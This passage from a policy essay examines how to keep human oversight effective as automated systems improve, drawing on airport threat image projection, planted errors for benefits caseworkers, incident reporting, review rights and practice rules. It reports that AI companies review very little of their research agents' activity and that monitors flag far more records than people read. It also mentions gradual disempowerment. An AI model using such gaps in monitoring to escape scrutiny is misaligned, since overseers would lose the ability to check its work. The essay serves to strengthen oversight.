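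The power to narrow a service is more useful than the power to cancel it, because officials may hesitate to shut down a service that thousands of patients use. Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the state amend the company's plan only if all parties sign. In practice, the state could probably get the company to sign by threatening to cancel.

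The main weakness of such permits is that they depend on the agency's willingness to act. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives as reasons that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot later. That was reasonable at that stage. But the office running the pilots is supposed to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and an agency that can tighten a permit without legislation can usually loosen it too. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill pilot, so a second regulator is unlikely to step in.

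### Planting failures on purpose

Airport security staff also look for threats that almost never appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people miss a larger share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when half do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that no target is there.

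Many airports test screeners with fake threats. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag, and the screener finds out afterwards whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets managers score them. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of the fake threats on average. They asked 51 professional screeners to judge 600 of the X-ray images containing these threats. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that 34 per cent looked unrealistic. Some showed an object passing through the heel of a shoe,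 or a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Threats looked unrealistic in 65 per cent of cases when projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8 per cent when projected onto bags.

If screeners learn to recognize the fakes, their scores will exaggerate how well they would detect a real bomb. The study measured how realistic the fakes were. It did not measure whether they improve detection of real threats, which would be very hard to do because real threats are so rare. Planted failures are therefore easier to justify as a way to test oversight than as a way to improve it. Anthropic's coding study used dangerous commands as this kind of test.

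In the benefits office, a caseworker checks 200 random files a month. About one contains a real error, and if she misses it, nobody knows. If the office added ten files with known errors each month, the share of her files containing an error would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. After a year and 120 planted errors, the office would know her detection rate to within about nine percentage points. Checking the extra files would take her 100 minutes a month. The office would also have to prepare them and make sure that no planted decision reached a claimant.

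The office would also have to count the good decisions she rejects, or she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure that combines the two:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good decisions rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 88 per cent of errors and rejects 5 per cent of good decisions scores about 2.8, while one who catches 95 per cent but rejects 40 per cent of good decisions scores 1.9. Gan and Gan also warn that planted errors show only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. For example, an office that had never suspected a problem with irregular wages wouldn't have planted errors of that kind.

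### Incident reports and standing investigators

Compulsory reports can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant as a test. Suppose that 50 benefits offices use the same software, and that one in ten victims of its errors appeals and wins. Each office loses about five appeals a month, which looks like bad luck. A central body that received every office's reports would see 250 lost appeals a month, 200 of them from seasonal workers, who make only 1.2 per cent of claims. It could find this pattern even if no office had suspected it, as long as the reports recorded how each claimant earned a living.

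Aviation goes further by having permanent investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the agency that regulates airlines. It doesn't need public outrage to begin an inquiry, because investigating is its ordinary work. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report near misses confidentially to a program run by NASA. Such bodies keep studying failures after the public has moved on, although the safety board can recommend changes but not order them.

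A permanent outside investigator with access to welfare officials' files might have helped end Robodebt sooner. If officials had been required to report each tribunal loss, the investigator could have asked in 2017 why tribunals kept rejecting income averaging.

Reporting rules can still leave gaps. Robotaxi companies, for example, must report their crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. An organization can also report only the failures it notices, so a benefits office will miss wrongful refusals that look correct on paper unless a claimant contests them.

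AI companies have no consistent duty to report how closely people supervise the AI agents that do their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from the companies' voluntary disclosures that staff review less than 0.01 per cent of these agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people read around 50. Companies publish such figures irregularly and choose their own measures, so outsiders can't follow the trend. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety firm Apollo Research, want a federal standards centre to define common measures for companies to report to the government. This would take little effort compared with inspecting the work itself, but officials would learn only how much checking people do and not how well they do it.

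### A right to a person, however rare the errors

Governments can also give everyone a right to human review that doesn't lapse when the software improves. If the right applied only above a certain error rate, claimants with unusual problems would lose it once the average error rate fell below that level. Some evidence suggests that people value such a right for its own sake. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment wanted an appeal about as much at the lower error rates as at the highest.

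The right is fairly cheap because most people never use it. If one claimant in a hundred asked for a caseworker, the office would spend about 17 hours and £500 a month on reviews, compared with £50,000 for reading every file. Utah's prescription pilots already include a similar right, which lets patients ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time without giving a reason.

Some claimants won't know about the right, and the reviewer may just approve what the software decided. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation to disagree with the machine.

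A reviewer who almost never overturns the software's decisions might be rubber-stamping them, or the software might be right. The office could find out which by planting wrongful refusals among the cases and checking whether the reviewer catches them. It could also have the reviewer decide each case before seeing the software's answer, which takes longer but prevents the reviewer from simply following it. Without checks like these, Green's objection applies to review rights too, because a useless appeal can make a bad system look acceptable.

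### Regular practice without the machine

Reviewers also need to be able to do the job, and some regulators require them to practise it. Gan and Gan describe the rules for American nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and every operator takes an annual test. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

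There is reasonable evidence that practice matters. In a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total experience did. This is a correlation, but it comes from experienced professionals doing a realistic task. Rules about practice are hard to enforce. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the agency could not tell how often they did.

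Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much human skill to maintain. In simulations, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first breaks down. With an excellent checker, it catches 99.3 per cent while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first breaks down, because the organisation has stopped routine practice. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error, yet still find it cheapest to let the skill decline. Making an office liable for its mistakes might therefore not be enough to keep its caseworkers in practice.

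Promising to retrain people when the need arises isn't enough, because their skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. If skill fades by 10 per cent a month and new training takes four months to have any effect, people who start with exactly the minimum skill will have 73 per cent of it when they make the fourth month's decisions. To stay at or above the minimum, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times as much.

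In the model, guaranteeing that people could always catch at least half the errors raised the organisation's total costs by about 15 per cent when the automated checker was excellent. It added no cost with weaker checkers, because the organisation would have kept that much skill anyway. A rule requiring practice therefore looks more wasteful as the checker improves. Practice can also become a formality, like clicking "approve", so the rule should include a test on files the caseworker hasn't seen before.

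### Broader remedies for disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues focus on institutions that stop needing people at all, so their remedies are broader. They want governments and researchers to measure human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex legislation has become. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They also propose faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

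Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these approaches could fail. Researchers have no outside reference point for measuring how well a whole society serves its people. Limits on AI also sacrifice some of its benefits, and the greater the sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits. A country that adopts them alone may lose ground to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

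Their point about incentives is a reason to prefer cheap checks. A manager gains little by evading a £600 check of seasonal workers' claims, but a lot by evading a £50,000 reading of every file. A small check that demonstrably works is therefore more likely to survive years of pressure than a large one that looks thorough.

### Acting while people are worried

Somebody has to enact each of these measures, and the people who would gain the most from them often don't know it yet. This is a reason to act while public concern is high, as it was in the autumn of 2026. If the public behaves like a thermostat, demand for oversight will fall once a law passes, so the first law may be the only one for some time. It would be wise for that law to fund investigators, because they will still be working after public interest fades.

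Rules written at such a moment may preserve checks that have become useless. A law requiring a caseworker to read every file would have reduced errors with the benefits office's old software, but would increase them with the current software. Such a law would be hard to repeal, as New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol has been. The caseworkers' union would defend the requirement, and few voters would want to be seen removing a human safeguard.

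Lawmakers can reduce this risk with a law that permanently guarantees incident reports, planted tests and review on request, but lets an agency drop routine file-reading once an independent audit shows that it does more harm than good for every group of claimants. Industry would lobby that agency, probably with more success than it would have in a public vote. But the agency would at least have to publish the results for seasonal workers before it let the caseworkers go.
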